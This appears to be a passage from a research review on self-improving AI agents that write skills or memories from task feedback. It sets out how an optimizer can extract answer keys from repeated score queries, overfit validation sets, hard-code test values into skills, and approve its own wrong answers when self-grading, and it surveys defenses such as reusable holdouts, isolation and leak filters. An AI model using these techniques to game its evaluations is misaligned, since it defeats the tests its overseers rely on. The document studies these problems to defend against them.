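Feedback that reveals little at a time can reveal the whole answer key if the lesson writer can ask for it often enough. For example, a test of 20 yes-or-no questions might return only the total score. The lesson writer can answer yes to every question, note the score, and then change the first answer to no. If the score rises by one, the correct answer is no, and if it falls by one, the correct answer is yes. Repeating this for the other 19 questions recovers the key from at most 21 scores, one for the all-yes answers and one for each change.

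Changing several answers at once can be faster. No strategy can guarantee finding the answer key with four scores, because four totals between 0 and 20 have only 194,481 possible combinations, fewer than the 1,048,576 possible answer keys.

Pass-or-fail feedback on each question lets the writer find the answer by elimination. If a question has *k* options and the writer never repeats a wrong one, it knows the answer after at most *k* − 1 failures, so a four-option question takes at most three.

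A lesson writer can run such tests only if it can influence individual answers, for example by storing "answer yes to question 7". Hiding the validation questions makes that harder. But an average score offers less protection if the writer can choose which tasks go into it. HarnessOpt-Bench's protocol lets optimizers request a score on a subset of the validation tasks, so a request for a single task would reveal that task's result. The limit of 100 validation calls would be enough to score every task separately, since the largest validation set has 98 tasks. In practice, the optimizers made a few large requests, with a median of eight calls across development and validation together.

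*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that someone can exploit a machine-learning competition's leaderboard using overall scores alone. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. After *k* submissions against *n* hidden answers, the combined list beats chance by an amount on the order of √(*k*/*n*). In a simulation, the combined list improved markedly on the 4,000 answers the leaderboard used but did no better than guessing on 8,000 others.

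A lesson writer that merges whichever edits raise the validation score does something similar, although its edits aren't random and some are real improvements. In HarnessOpt-Bench, 115 of the 162 final versions with a validation score got a lower score on the test tasks than the best validation score in their run. Ursekar and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this comes from overfitting and how much from differences between the validation and test tasks.

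### Two ways to reuse a test set

Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence what the analyst tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if all the results so far fit into *k* bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2^*k* different next analyses. A misleading result that would have probability β in an analysis planned in advance therefore has probability at most 2^*k* × β in an adaptive one.

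Their *reusable holdout* limits those bits by answering, where possible, with something the analyst already knows. The analyst has full access to the training set but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For an agent's pass rate, the rule is:

```
if |holdout rate - training rate| > T + noise:
    return holdout rate + new noise
    reduce the budget B by 1
otherwise:
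    return training rate
```

T is a small threshold such as 0.01. When the two rates agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. When they differ, the analyst gets a noisy version of the holdout rate and uses up part of the budget, B. Once B reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the analyst asks *m* questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − β. The guarantee lasts until the analyst has overfitted B times, and requires a holdout set on the order of

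ln(*m*/β)/τ² × min{B, √(B ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

The required number of holdout tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so asking more questions adds relatively little to the requirement as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the constants are large. For 100 questions, at most ten of which expose overfitting, the explicit condition in the theorem requires nearly 14 million holdout tasks to keep the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter settings are possible, but agent benchmarks often have fewer than a hundred validation tasks.

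The budget also suits lesson writers poorly. They have usually read the training traces, so they tend to score better on training tasks than on other tasks, and gaps like those Piao and colleagues measured would use up the budget quickly.

The *Ladder* answers a narrower question: what is the best score so far? It stores the best released score, R, and announces a new one only if it is higher by a margin η. Blum and Hardt write the rule for error rates. For pass rates it becomes:

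```
if new rate > R + η:
    R = new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η
return R
```

A submission that is slightly better, equal or much worse gets the same reply, so the attacker can't tell small differences apart. Since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, R can rise only about 1/η times however many submissions arrive. For *k* submissions and *n* holdout tasks, a suitable margin keeps the error of the announced best score on the order of

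(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

No method can do better than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). On an ordinary leaderboard under attack, the error grows with √*k*.

This bound too requires far more tasks than most agent benchmarks have. With 100 submissions and a margin of ten points, guaranteeing an error below 20 points with 95% confidence takes more than 5,000 tasks. The Ladder did well in practice, though. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its margin from the variation between submissions, and their majority-vote attack biased it only slightly. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as the organizer's leaderboard.

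Both guarantees assume that the holdout tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the future tasks, and that the analyst has no other way to learn the holdout answers. Sibling tasks are not independent, so 50 tasks from five templates provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of tasks the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several lesson writers that query the same tasks and share their results would cause the same problem.

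### What lesson-writing systems have adopted

Lesson-writing systems seem to have borrowed the ideas without running either algorithm as published. The closest is VALVE, a system for coding agents that Li, Hao and colleagues describe in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026). It keeps new skills only if they raise the pass rate on a fixed set of 50 tasks by at least two percentage points, or three more passes in 150 attempts. As with the Ladder, the margin limits how often the best score can rise, here to at most 50 times. But VALVE uses the margin to decide what to store rather than what to announce. Li and colleagues prove their own bound for repeated use of the same tasks and cite neither of the 2015 papers.

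Other systems handle reuse more loosely. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) relies on a separate validation set and a standard bound for choosing among candidates, provided the set is independent of the training data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) cites the work on adaptive data analysis but doesn't fully model reuse. It adds a correction that makes new versions harder to accept, and notes that an overly strong correction may also reject useful ones. A theoretical paper, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), extends the Ladder to feedback that contains more than one score.

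VERSE cites both 2015 papers and uses their reasoning to bound how far a validation score can flatter the chosen harness. After T rounds with *m* validation tasks, the expected excess is at most

√((ln|F| + ln(T + 1)) / 2*m*)

|F| is the number of different sequences of feedback that the optimizer could have received. For VERSE's six rounds and 50 validation tasks, the limit is 14 percentage points with no feedback, 25 if the optimizer learns after each round whether the score improved, and 51 if it sees the score itself. With a complete list of fixed and broken tasks, the limit exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the number of possible messages is small relative to the validation set. They return the list anyway, because it shows the optimizer which edits worked on tasks it had not read.

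## Keeping answers from the lesson writer, and what that costs

Redacting feedback one message at a time is fragile, so some developers decide in advance which files the lesson writer can open. EvoSkill v2 gives the writer full answers to the training tasks and nothing about any other task. OpenSkill hides the real tests for every task and has a separate model session write substitutes. CoEvoSkills also uses substitute tests, but it runs the real ones a few times to check whether the substitutes are strict enough.

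### Answers to the training tasks only

An EvoSkill v2 run starts with an agent called the benchmark adaptor, which reads the user's description of the benchmark, the data and the grader. It writes a fixed list assigning every task to the training, validation or held-out set, then fills a reference folder for the lesson writer. Huang and colleagues instruct it to leave out the grader, any description of how the grader works, and anything about validation or held-out tasks. Everything else goes into the folder, including, for SpreadsheetBench v2, the correct finished workbook for each training task.

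In each round, the solver attempts every training and validation task three times. The program that runs the loop copies the training attempts to the lesson writer's machine, along with their scores and the files the solver left behind. It never uploads validation or held-out attempts or scores, and the machine can reach only the language model over the network. The writer then revises the skills for the next round. After the last round, the solver attempts the held-out tasks with the final skills. The adaptor and the writer are separate agents because one agent doing both jobs could raise its score by moving difficult tasks out of the test set.

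*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which already showed answers to the lesson writer but not to the solver. That version used validation scores to choose between skills. Version 2 instead keeps every set of skills the writer produces and uses validation scores only to track progress, so not even a single pass or fail from validation can leak into the memory.

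The isolation depends on the adaptor, which can read the held-out answers and the grader's code while it prepares the folder. One misfiled document would break the isolation, so Huang and colleagues checked the folders by hand.

Nothing stops the writer from copying training answers into the skills. Its instructions only warn that a skill describing particular training tasks will not transfer. Three of the four final skills for SpreadsheetBench v2 name training files in their descriptions, and two of those three cover template folders that contain no validation or held-out tasks. Such details are unlikely to help on the held-out tasks, but they could inflate a score on the training tasks.

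Isolation doesn't protect against a faulty grader either, as the earlier version's shortcut of never recalculating formulas showed. Partly for this reason, Huang and colleagues have the user, not an agent, supply the grader, and they recommend checking it before a run. In version 2, the writer never receives the grader's code, but it still learned a good deal about the grading. In one skill's description, the goal is to make the values "match a hidden golden model exactly", and according to another, the grader checks template tasks cell by cell.

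### How much the training answers helped

Huang and colleagues compared EvoSkill v2 with two other systems on SpreadsheetBench v2. SkillOpt revises a single skill document through separate model calls and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. SkillBoost starts a new agent session each round and keeps an edit if more training tasks pass and there are few new failures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both solver and lesson writer in all three systems. The solver attempted each of the 104 held-out tasks three times, for 312 episodes, and an episode passed only if the workbook matched the reference.

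In the first experiment, all three lesson writers received details of the correct answers to the training tasks. In the second, they received only the pass-or-fail result of each training attempt, and the expected workbooks were no longer in EvoSkill v2's folder.

The researchers ran the same comparison on the banking tasks of τ³-bench, where the solver plays a bank's customer-service agent. To pass, it must leave the bank's database in the right state or make the expected tool calls. The solver was Claude Haiku 5.5, a less capable model. The 31 held-out tasks gave 93 episodes. The training answers were the simulated customers' scripts and the expected tool calls.

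| Held-out episodes passed | Spreadsheets, detailed answers | Spreadsheets, pass or fail | Banking, detailed answers | Banking, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 81 | 81 | 26 | 26 |
| SkillBoost | 101 | 85 | 36 | 23 |
| SkillOpt | 102 | 107 | 43 | 37 |
| EvoSkill v2 | 126 | 105 | 48 | 41 |
| EvoSkill v2, Haiku as writer | – | – | 46 | 33 |

When the lesson writer saw the answers, EvoSkill v2 passed 40.4% of the spreadsheet episodes, compared with 33.7% without them and 26.0% with no skill. A little over half of the total gain on the spreadsheets, and about two-thirds on the banking tasks, came without any answers. Haiku, the less capable writer, depended on the answers more than Sonnet did. With them, it came within two episodes of Sonnet, but when it saw only pass or fail, its gain over having no skill was about half of Sonnet's. Detailed answers lowered the score only for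 SkillOpt on the spreadsheets.

The systems also received different amounts of detail. SkillOpt received every wrong cell with its expected and actual values, SkillBoost received only the first, and EvoSkill v2 received the whole expected workbook. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes it hard to tell whether EvoSkill v2's lead comes from its learning loop. With only pass-or-fail results, EvoSkill v2 had no lead on the spreadsheets, though its writer cost $0.53, compared with $6.65 for SkillOpt's. With answers, its writer cost $12.84, but the researchers warn against comparing its two costs because the runs used different versions of Claude Code.

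Each figure also comes from a single learning run, although the solver attempted every held-out task three times. Learning runs can vary a good deal. *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* explores ways to improve an agent on 89 command-line tasks, and five of its learning runs from the same starting point scored between 69.65% and 74.77%. EvoSkill v2's 6.7-point gain from answers on the spreadsheets is not much larger than that 5.1-point range, so its exact size means little. Better evidence that answers help is that six of the seven comparisons favor them.

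The training scores give some idea of how much the writer fitted its skills to the training tasks. This table covers the spreadsheet run with detailed answers and counts tasks out of 57 in each set:

| Skills | Training: passed all three attempts | Training: failed all three | Validation: passed all three | Validation: failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 43 | 5 | 47 |
| After first revision | 27 | 19 | 14 | 38 |
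| After second revision | 36 | 9 | 10 | 38 |
| After third revision | – | – | 11 | 38 |

The first revision helped on both the training and validation tasks. The second helped only on the training tasks, as one would expect if the writer had started storing rules specific to them. But the held-out results complicate this explanation, because the final skills passed 126 episodes and the earlier set with the best validation score passed 111. Either the later revisions taught something the validation tasks didn't measure, or chance variation hid the improvement.

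Training scores also rose far more than validation scores in a banking run where the lesson writer had no access to the training answers. A lesson writer can therefore overfit even when it receives only traces and pass-or-fail results.

The answers may have helped EvoSkill v2 more than SkillOpt because EvoSkill v2's lesson writer had tools for using them. It wrote a script that recalculated the solver's workbook and compared each cell with the expected one, so it could test its explanation of a failure before storing it. SkillOpt's optimizer made 40 separate model calls in the same experiment and could not open a workbook in any of them. Huang and colleagues prefer an agent with tools for this reason, but they did not run EvoSkill v2 without its tools to check whether they made the difference.

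Some of the gain may also come from learning the benchmark's conventions, as with Hippo's lesson about shipping. One skill lists quirks of the original spreadsheets that the solver must leave alone when it repairs errors. That advice helps on held-out tasks made by the same people, but an accountant with different workbooks might want the quirks fixed.

### Substitute tests built from outside knowledge

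An agent in everyday use may have no answer key to split. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkill*, therefore start with only a task description and its input files. Their system builds both the skill and the tests for it, in five steps:

1. A model writes a research query about the software, methods and common mistakes relevant to the task. A filter removes the benchmark's name, and a research agent searches the web and returns a background document.
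2. A second search looks for facts that a test can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a result that someone can calculate by hand.
3. The lesson writer turns the background document into one to four skills and uses them to attempt the task.
4. A separate session of the model writes up to 60 exact tests. It can see the task, the input files, the output and the checkable facts, but not the writer's reasoning or code.
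5. If a test fails, the writer receives the failure and a diagnosis and revises the skills, up to three times. If the failure seems to come from missing knowledge, the system can search again.

The real tests and reference solutions stay outside the container where both models work, so the lesson writer can't copy an expected value from a test file or an error message. Yan and colleagues searched the run logs and found no references to the real test files in the agents' traces.

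The web search filter removes the benchmark's name, but a query in the task's own words could still find a published solution. The paper also contradicts itself about the real tests. Its audit states that the system never runs them while writing skills, but also mentions that the system uses one real pass-or-fail result when it asks the test writer for deeper tests. That result would reveal little about the test, but it would still be feedback from the target task, which OpenSkill is supposed to do without.

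On SkillsBench, a set of professional tasks for testing skills, OpenSkill raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6%. Skills written by human experts raised it to 44.5%. With GPT-5.2, the score rose from 25.0% to 42.1%. Creating the skills took about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens per task.

The substitute tests were much less reliable than those scores might suggest. Yan and colleagues compared them with the real tests on 84 tasks:

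| | Earned credit on the real tests | Earned none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the substitute tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed the substitute tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Tasks that passed the substitute tests earned credit on the real ones 57% of the time, compared with 49% for all 84 tasks, so a substitute pass is only weak evidence of the real result. The output was nearly right in 12 of the 25 false passes, meeting 81% of the real tests on average. Another 11 were about half right, often with the correct format but the wrong contents, and two were entirely wrong. The substitute tests themselves had broken down in five of the eight false failures.

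In a sample of 15 tasks, a language model judged that the substitute tests covered 120 of the 135 things the real tests were meant to check. This coverage is compatible with the many false passes, because a test can check the right property against the wrong value or allow too much error.

A lesson writer can also overfit to substitute tests. On SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning problems, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% without skills. OpenSkill reached 82.7% with a limit of three rounds of revision, but fell to 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten, both below the score without skills. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the substitute tests. The lesson writer had no real answers to memorize, but it could still fit its skills to the test writer's mistakes.

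### Substitute tests that become stricter

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the real tests to find out when the substitute tests are too weak. As in OpenSkill, a separate session writes the substitute tests without seeing the skills or the lesson writer's reasoning. When these tests fail, the lesson writer receives a diagnosis and revises the skills. Once they pass, the system runs the real tests in a fresh environment and tells the lesson writer only whether they passed. If the real tests fail, the test writer must write stricter substitute tests without learning which real test failed.

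The system can run the real tests up to five times per task and stops at the first pass. The results can therefore come in only six sequences, from an immediate pass to five failures, which give the lesson writer less than three bits of information. That is enough to show that the substitute tests missed something, but too little to reveal an expected value.

The system also keeps the version of the skill with the best real score, and Zhang and colleagues evaluate that skill on the same task. Their headline result on SkillsBench, 71.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 compared with 30.6% without skills, is therefore not a score on held-out tasks. During learning, the system achieved a perfect real score on 75 of the 85 tasks (88%). The lower average in later runs suggests that some skills had passed partly by luck, and stopping at the first pass would keep such skills.

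Neither CoEvoSkills nor OpenSkill prevents the writer from storing a solution it worked out itself. The final evaluation uses the same task, so a stored solution would raise the score.

One of the CoEvoSkills tasks shows how substitute and real tests can disagree. The agent had to find a planet's orbital period from the dips in a star's brightness and report it to five decimal places.

| Round | Substitute tests passed | Real tests passed |
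|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | Not run |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | Not run, because the writer had skipped a required step |
| 3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 19 of 22 | Not run |
| 6 | 22 of 22 | 4 of 4 |

Substitute tests can be too lenient in one round and too strict in another. In round 3, they accepted any period within 1% of the test writer's estimate, while the real test required all five decimals. In round 5, the test writer calculated a period of 3.24158 days with a cruder method and rejected the lesson writer's more accurate 3.24156.

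Zhang and colleagues write that the lesson writer abandoned its first method only after seeing a score of 75% twice, but in the system they describe, it should have seen only "fail". Either their account is loosely worded, or the lesson writer saw the percentage and so learned that three of the four real tests had passed.

An experiment without the substitute tests suggests that their detailed diagnoses, which were made without an answer key, produced most of the improvement. When the lesson writer saw only the real pass or fail result, the score was 41.1%, about 30 points below the 71.1% reached with the substitute tests. An agent that only read the background documents supplied for each task scored 42.4%, so five rounds of pass or fail results added nothing measurable. The 41.1% and 42.4% figures each come from a single run, but both are far below 71.1%.

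OpenSkill scores far lower on the same benchmark, at 43.6%, but the gap doesn't measure how much the real pass-or-fail results help. CoEvoSkills also starts with background documents, and the two papers' baselines differ by about five points without skills and nine points with human-written skills.

### When the agent grades its own work

Without tests, a language model has to decide from the trace whether an attempt succeeded. ReasoningBank works this way, using the same model as agent and judge. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 72.7% of the time, so more than a quarter of the attempts entered memory with the wrong label. The agent's success rate still rose from 39.0% without memory to 49.7% with it.

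To test how much judging errors matter, Ouyang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels. Success rates hardly changed between 70% and 90% label accuracy, although fully correct labels worked best. They conclude that ReasoningBank tolerates a noisy judge.

Real judging errors are not random, however. A model tends to approve mistakes that look right to it, and is likely to repeat them when it reads them in its memory. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

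Asadolahi and colleagues model how this builds up. Let *p* be the share of approved memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

e(p) = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory, and κ is how strongly bad memories increase its errors. If the judge approves a share ℓ of wrong answers and *s* of right ones, the memory settles where

p = e(p)ℓ / (e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s)

In an invented example, an agent with a clean memory gets 40% of tasks wrong, and it approves half of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If its memory had no effect on later work, 27% of the approved entries would be wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues measured the strength of this effect, κ, at about 0.38 for an agent that writes database queries. At that strength, the share of wrong entries rises to 41% and the agent's error rate to 56%. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows how these errors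 can compound, whereas random label noise would not.

Using a stronger judge helped little. The original scores for Haiku's stored answers had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, where 1 is perfect. Regrading the answers with GPT-5.4 raised the correlation to 0.32, and averaging three judges' scores raised it to only 0.27 because the judges made many of the same errors. A verifier that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81, but factual questions suit this method unusually well because their answers can often be looked up.

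The result also matters for substitute tests. A separate session has no access to the lesson writer's reasoning, but if it runs the same model, as in CoEvoSkills, it may have the same blind spots. OpenSkill's use of outside facts can avoid this problem, at least where someone has published a fact the test can use.

Self-graded memory was still useful in these experiments. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by querying databases, an agent with self-graded memory scored 54.0%, compared with 52.4% without memory. When the researchers lowered the scores of suspicious memory entries, without consulting any correct answers, the agent reached 56.9%. Leaving self-grading uncorrected therefore lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, nearly twice the 1.6 points gained by adding self-graded memory.

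### Should the lesson writer see training answers?

Huang and colleagues treat the answers to training tasks as teaching material. As long as the training and held-out tasks are properly separated, copying a training answer does not raise the held-out score. Zhang and colleagues object that the first EvoSkill relied on answers that real users often do not have. Their objection is more about availability than leakage, and the two positions are compatible, since a developer could use answers where they exist and tests elsewhere.

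Showing the lesson writer the answers improved held-out results in six of Huang and colleagues' seven comparisons, and it helped the less capable lesson writer more than the stronger one. In Ouyang and colleagues' simulation, true labels worked better than noisy ones, which also suggests that showing the answers helps.

The best evidence for hiding answers from the lesson writer is CoEvoSkills' 30-point gain from diagnoses written without the answer key. SkillOpt's better spreadsheet score without answers is also consistent with this, though a difference of five episodes could easily be chance. Neither result settles the question, because Huang and colleagues compared full answers with pass or fail, and Zhang and colleagues compared substitute diagnoses with pass or fail. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would give the same lesson writer either the answers or substitute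 diagnoses for the same training tasks, then score both sets of skills on held-out tasks.

Withholding results can also make lessons vague. In the Terminal-Bench study, the lesson writer never saw a test result and had to work from the traces and a model's ratings of them. It tended to store advice the solver already knew, such as checking whether a package is installed. The skills it wrote still raised the score from 65.9% to about 73%.

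The study's best score, 76.5%, needed human help. The researchers compared the agent's successful and failed attempts, found the wrong assumptions behind particular failures, and wrote a checklist to catch them. One item, about choosing between methods of scaling data, came from a task in which the agent had picked the wrong one. They then scored the agent on the same 89 tasks. The automated writer never saw the results, but the researchers did, and their checklist carried what they had learned from those tasks into the memory.

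## Rules and filters on what may be stored

A lesson writer that never sees a gold solution can still save details specific to one task, because traces and test results contain many of them. Developers can filter out those details when the writer saves a lesson. Some set rules for what a lesson may contain and check the lessons by hand. Others run a program that compares each lesson with the answer.

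### What may stay in a skill

SKILLREVISE uses a list of five kinds of leak to check that only reusable guidance remains after a repair. One kind involves a shared set of repair principles that the writer consults whenever it revises a skill, so a task detail stored there could spread to many skills.

In this table, the leaked wordings are invented and the rewrites follow SKILLREVISE's guidance:

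| Kind of leak | What has to go | What can stay | Example of a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task answer | Final answers, exact patches, copied solution steps | Format checks, validation routines, the general order of work | "Set the maintenance cost to 48,200" becomes "Recalculate the cost from the input files and compare it with the saved report" |
| Instance identifier | Fixed paths, filenames, IDs and constants | Instructions for finding paths and formats in the current task | "Open plant_7.csv" becomes "Open the input file that the task names and read its column headings" |
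| Verifier fact | Hidden tests, expected outputs, unexplained thresholds | Checks of format, tolerance or completion markers | "Write 14 rows, because the test counts them" becomes "Reload the output and check that it has every field the task requires" |
| Overfitted repair | A fix that suits only the task just seen | A rule that also works on sibling tasks with different files or values | "Keep the yuan-to-euro rate at 0.127" becomes "Record the workbook's values before editing, then check that only the target cell changed" |
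| Leaked principle | Task facts or answers in the shared set | A short principle with a trigger, an action and a limit on its use | "The mug is on the second countertop" becomes "Keep track of where you have seen each object" |

In one of SKILLREVISE's cases, the solver had to update one cell of a spreadsheet embedded in a presentation, but it also corrupted an unrelated exchange rate, changing 0.127 to an error value. Storing the correct rate would have repaired only that file. The revised skill contains instructions to record the existing values, find the target cell from the slide, and compare the workbook before and after the edit. The solver passed with this skill.

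It is harder to decide which verifier facts may be stored. The checklist allows tolerances and bans "magic thresholds", but both can be numbers taken from a test. SKILLREVISE instructs the writer to record only requirements it can observe and to leave the others unknown. But a failure message can make an expected value observable, so this instruction doesn't settle whether the value belongs in a reusable skill.

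Whether a skill counts as leakage also depends on which tasks it is for. On software tasks, SKILLREVISE treats a patch recipe for one repository as leakage if the writer stores it as a general skill. A team that works in that repository every day might want the same recipe as ordinary project knowledge.

General advice can still be effective. In a manufacturing task, the skill that passed had the solver find the file paths and formats itself, apply the formulas in the plant's handbook and recalculate the result before finishing. A version of the system without the repair principles kept failing on that task. Across 86 tasks, removing the principles lowered passes from 53 to 45. But SKILLREVISE never compares its skills with skills that are allowed to keep task details, so it is unknown how much, if at all, excluding those details reduces passes.

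### Skills that guide and skills that solve

SKILLREVISE bases its boundary on a rule from *SkillsBench* (2026), whose skills mostly come from people. The benchmark runs each task with and without a skill to measure how much reusable guidance helps. If the skill explained how to reach one task's answer, the comparison would no longer measure that.

*SkillsBench* requires each skill to cover a class of tasks and explain how to approach them, without stating what to output. It bans task-specific filenames, paths, identifiers and constants, as well as values from the task description, references to particular tests, expected outputs, and exact commands that solve a benchmark task. Skill authors must also write the skills independently of the benchmark's specifications. An AI agent checks each submission, and the project rejects tasks that fail this check.

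*SkillsBench Review*, an independent critique, shows how hard this rule is to apply. One task is about changes in hedge funds' holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its skill includes a script for comparing those same two quarters. The skill does not contain the answer, and the question already gives the quarters. But with the script, the solver does not have to adapt a general method to those dates, so the score with the skill may overstate how much the skill would help with another year.

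The ban on values from the task description, read literally, covers those dates. The review also found that the task's own author had contributed every skill file it examined, which seems to conflict with the independence requirement.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to its own skills and hides reference solutions, expected values and verifier code from the agent. But outside collaborators own several of those skills, so the paper describes each one only by its purpose. Readers can't tell from that description whether the skill follows the rule.

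### Checking by hand

SKILLREVISE audited a sample of stored skills, revision records and ALFWorld principles and found no direct answer leakage, but it doesn't report the sample size. It calls the audit a qualitative safeguard and acknowledges that the audit cannot rule out leaks in discarded drafts or skills that overfit the checks the writer could see.

The revision logs give a rough count of hard-coding, meaning repairs that depend on overly specific values or shortcuts. The system logged 122 revisions for the 86 tasks from SkillsBench, and most entries list one main type of failure and sometimes others. Hard-coding was the main type in two revisions and a secondary one in ten, across nine tasks in total. Another 26 revisions had no structured log of failures.

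The hard-coding count alone can't show that leaks were rare. The model that revised a skill also wrote its log, so the count may miss hard-coding that the model did not recognize. A much higher number, 54 of 208, were labelled over-specific in a separate set of diagnoses from the same runs, but that label also covers skills that are too specific without containing an answer.

### A score from the same tasks

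SKILLREVISE's main result on SkillsBench is an increase from 31 to 53 of 86 tasks solved (36.05% to 61.63%), with GPT-5.5 both solving the tasks and writing the skills. The system writes a starting skill from the task description and its acceptance criteria, then revises it up to three times using the verifier's feedback on that same task. It stops as soon as a version passes, and keeps the version with the best result.

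The baseline without a skill gets one attempt at each task, while SKILLREVISE can make four. Extra attempts raise the score even if the skills do nothing. For instance, a solver with a 30% chance of passing a task has a 76% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts.

The starting skills passed 35 tasks. The total rose to 47 with one revision allowed, 51 with two, 53 with three and 56 with five. These totals count the pass that ended the search, so they may include lucky passes, as CoEvoSkills' scores during learning probably did.

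SKILLREVISE's main evidence against this explanation is a comparison with a simpler system that rewrote the skill three times using the same kind of feedback. After the third rewrite, the simpler system passed only 33 tasks, fewer than with the starting skills. But SKILLREVISE keeps the best version from any round, whereas the simpler system could have passed a task in its first round and failed it in its last. A fairer control would give the solver four attempts without a skill, or keep the best of the simple rewrites.

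Another experiment may show how much the scores vary. Without its diagnosis step, SKILLREVISE passed 28 tasks, seven fewer than the starting skills had. A system that keeps the best version should never do worse than its starting skills. Either the researchers selected skills differently in this experiment, or the starting skills passed fewer tasks when rerun.

The researchers also gave the skills revised for GPT-5.5 to four other solvers. They used 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded:

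| Solver | Passed with no skill | Passed with GPT-5.5's skill | Passed with a skill revised for this solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

All four did better with GPT-5.5's skills than without any, so the skills contain more than instructions suited to one model. Because the transferred skills were already fixed, extra attempts are less of a problem in this comparison. But the researchers chose tasks on which GPT-5.5 had already succeeded, which favors its skills.

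The transfer test cannot rule out leakage either, because it used the same tasks, and an answer stored in a skill would help any solver that could read it. Kimi's small gain suggests that the skills rarely contained complete solutions, but they may still have contained smaller details, such as a threshold from a test.

SKILLREVISE uses separate training tasks in its ALFWorld experiment. A model extracted ten repair principles from 25 household tasks, and these stayed fixed during testing on 100 others, so the principles did not come from the test tasks. The skills partly did, because the system continued to revise them using feedback from the test tasks and kept a revised version for 38 of those tasks. The solver passed 71 of the 100 test tasks with skills and 43 without.

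### Three lessons for testing filters

An automatic filter tries to catch leaks without a person reading every lesson. A small invented task shows how the common kinds differ. It asks, "What VAT rate applies to invoice 1187?" (VAT is a sales tax.) The gold solution is "20%", and the reference explanation reads:

> Invoice 1187 contains only adult clothing, which is standard-rated, so the VAT rate is 20%.

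The lesson writer might store any of these:

- Direct leak: "If a task asks about VAT on invoice 1187, answer 20%."
- Paraphrase: "If a task asks about VAT on invoice 1187, answer one-fifth."
- VAT rule: "The standard UK VAT rate is 20%, but children's clothes are zero-rated, so check each item."

A good filter would reject the direct leak and the paraphrase and keep the VAT rule, which is true of UK invoices in general.

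### Filters that compare words

The simplest filter searches each lesson for the gold solution, usually after removing differences in spacing and punctuation. If the solution is "20%", the filter catches a lesson that states it directly but misses one that says "one-fifth". It also wrongly rejects a VAT rule that contains "20%".

*AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied such a filter to the notes of an agent that answers questions about long documents. Another model received only the question and the notes, to test whether the notes contained enough to answer it. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote notes for 500 questions using the pages that contained the evidence, and the second model got at least partial credit on 224 of the questions.

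The filter removed 196 sets of notes that contained the gold solution. The model still earned credit with 98 (32.2%) of the 304 sets that remained. Guessing explains few of these, because the model earned credit on only 2.6% of all 500 questions when the notes were empty.

Those 98 cases are not necessarily leaks, because notes can support an answer without stating it, for example by listing the figures that add up to a total. Notes can also state the answer in other words, and the filter can't distinguish the two. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that exact copies of the answer do not explain all the successes.

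The removed notes are just as hard to classify. By subtraction, 126 of the 196 earned credit and 70 did not, so containing the answer string did not guarantee success. Some matches may be accidental, as when the answer is "3" and the notes mention page 3. Even a true match can be legitimate here, since the notes are meant to record evidence for that question. Zhou and colleagues considered a training penalty for notes that closely repeated the agent's answer, but decided against it because it could suppress useful evidence.

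Other filters look for copied passages. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a system that trains models on records of coding agents' work. The system rejects an attempt if the output of the agent's tools repeats any 12 consecutive tokens of hidden content, and it rejects a training record that shares eight consecutive words with a secret exam question. A developer could apply the same kind of check to stored lessons.

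A 12-token filter would catch a lesson that copied the reference explanation about adult clothing. It would keep the VAT rule, which shares only a few consecutive words with the explanation. Short answers are easy to leak without copying a passage, so the filter would miss both the direct leak and the paraphrase, which also share only a few consecutive words with the explanation.

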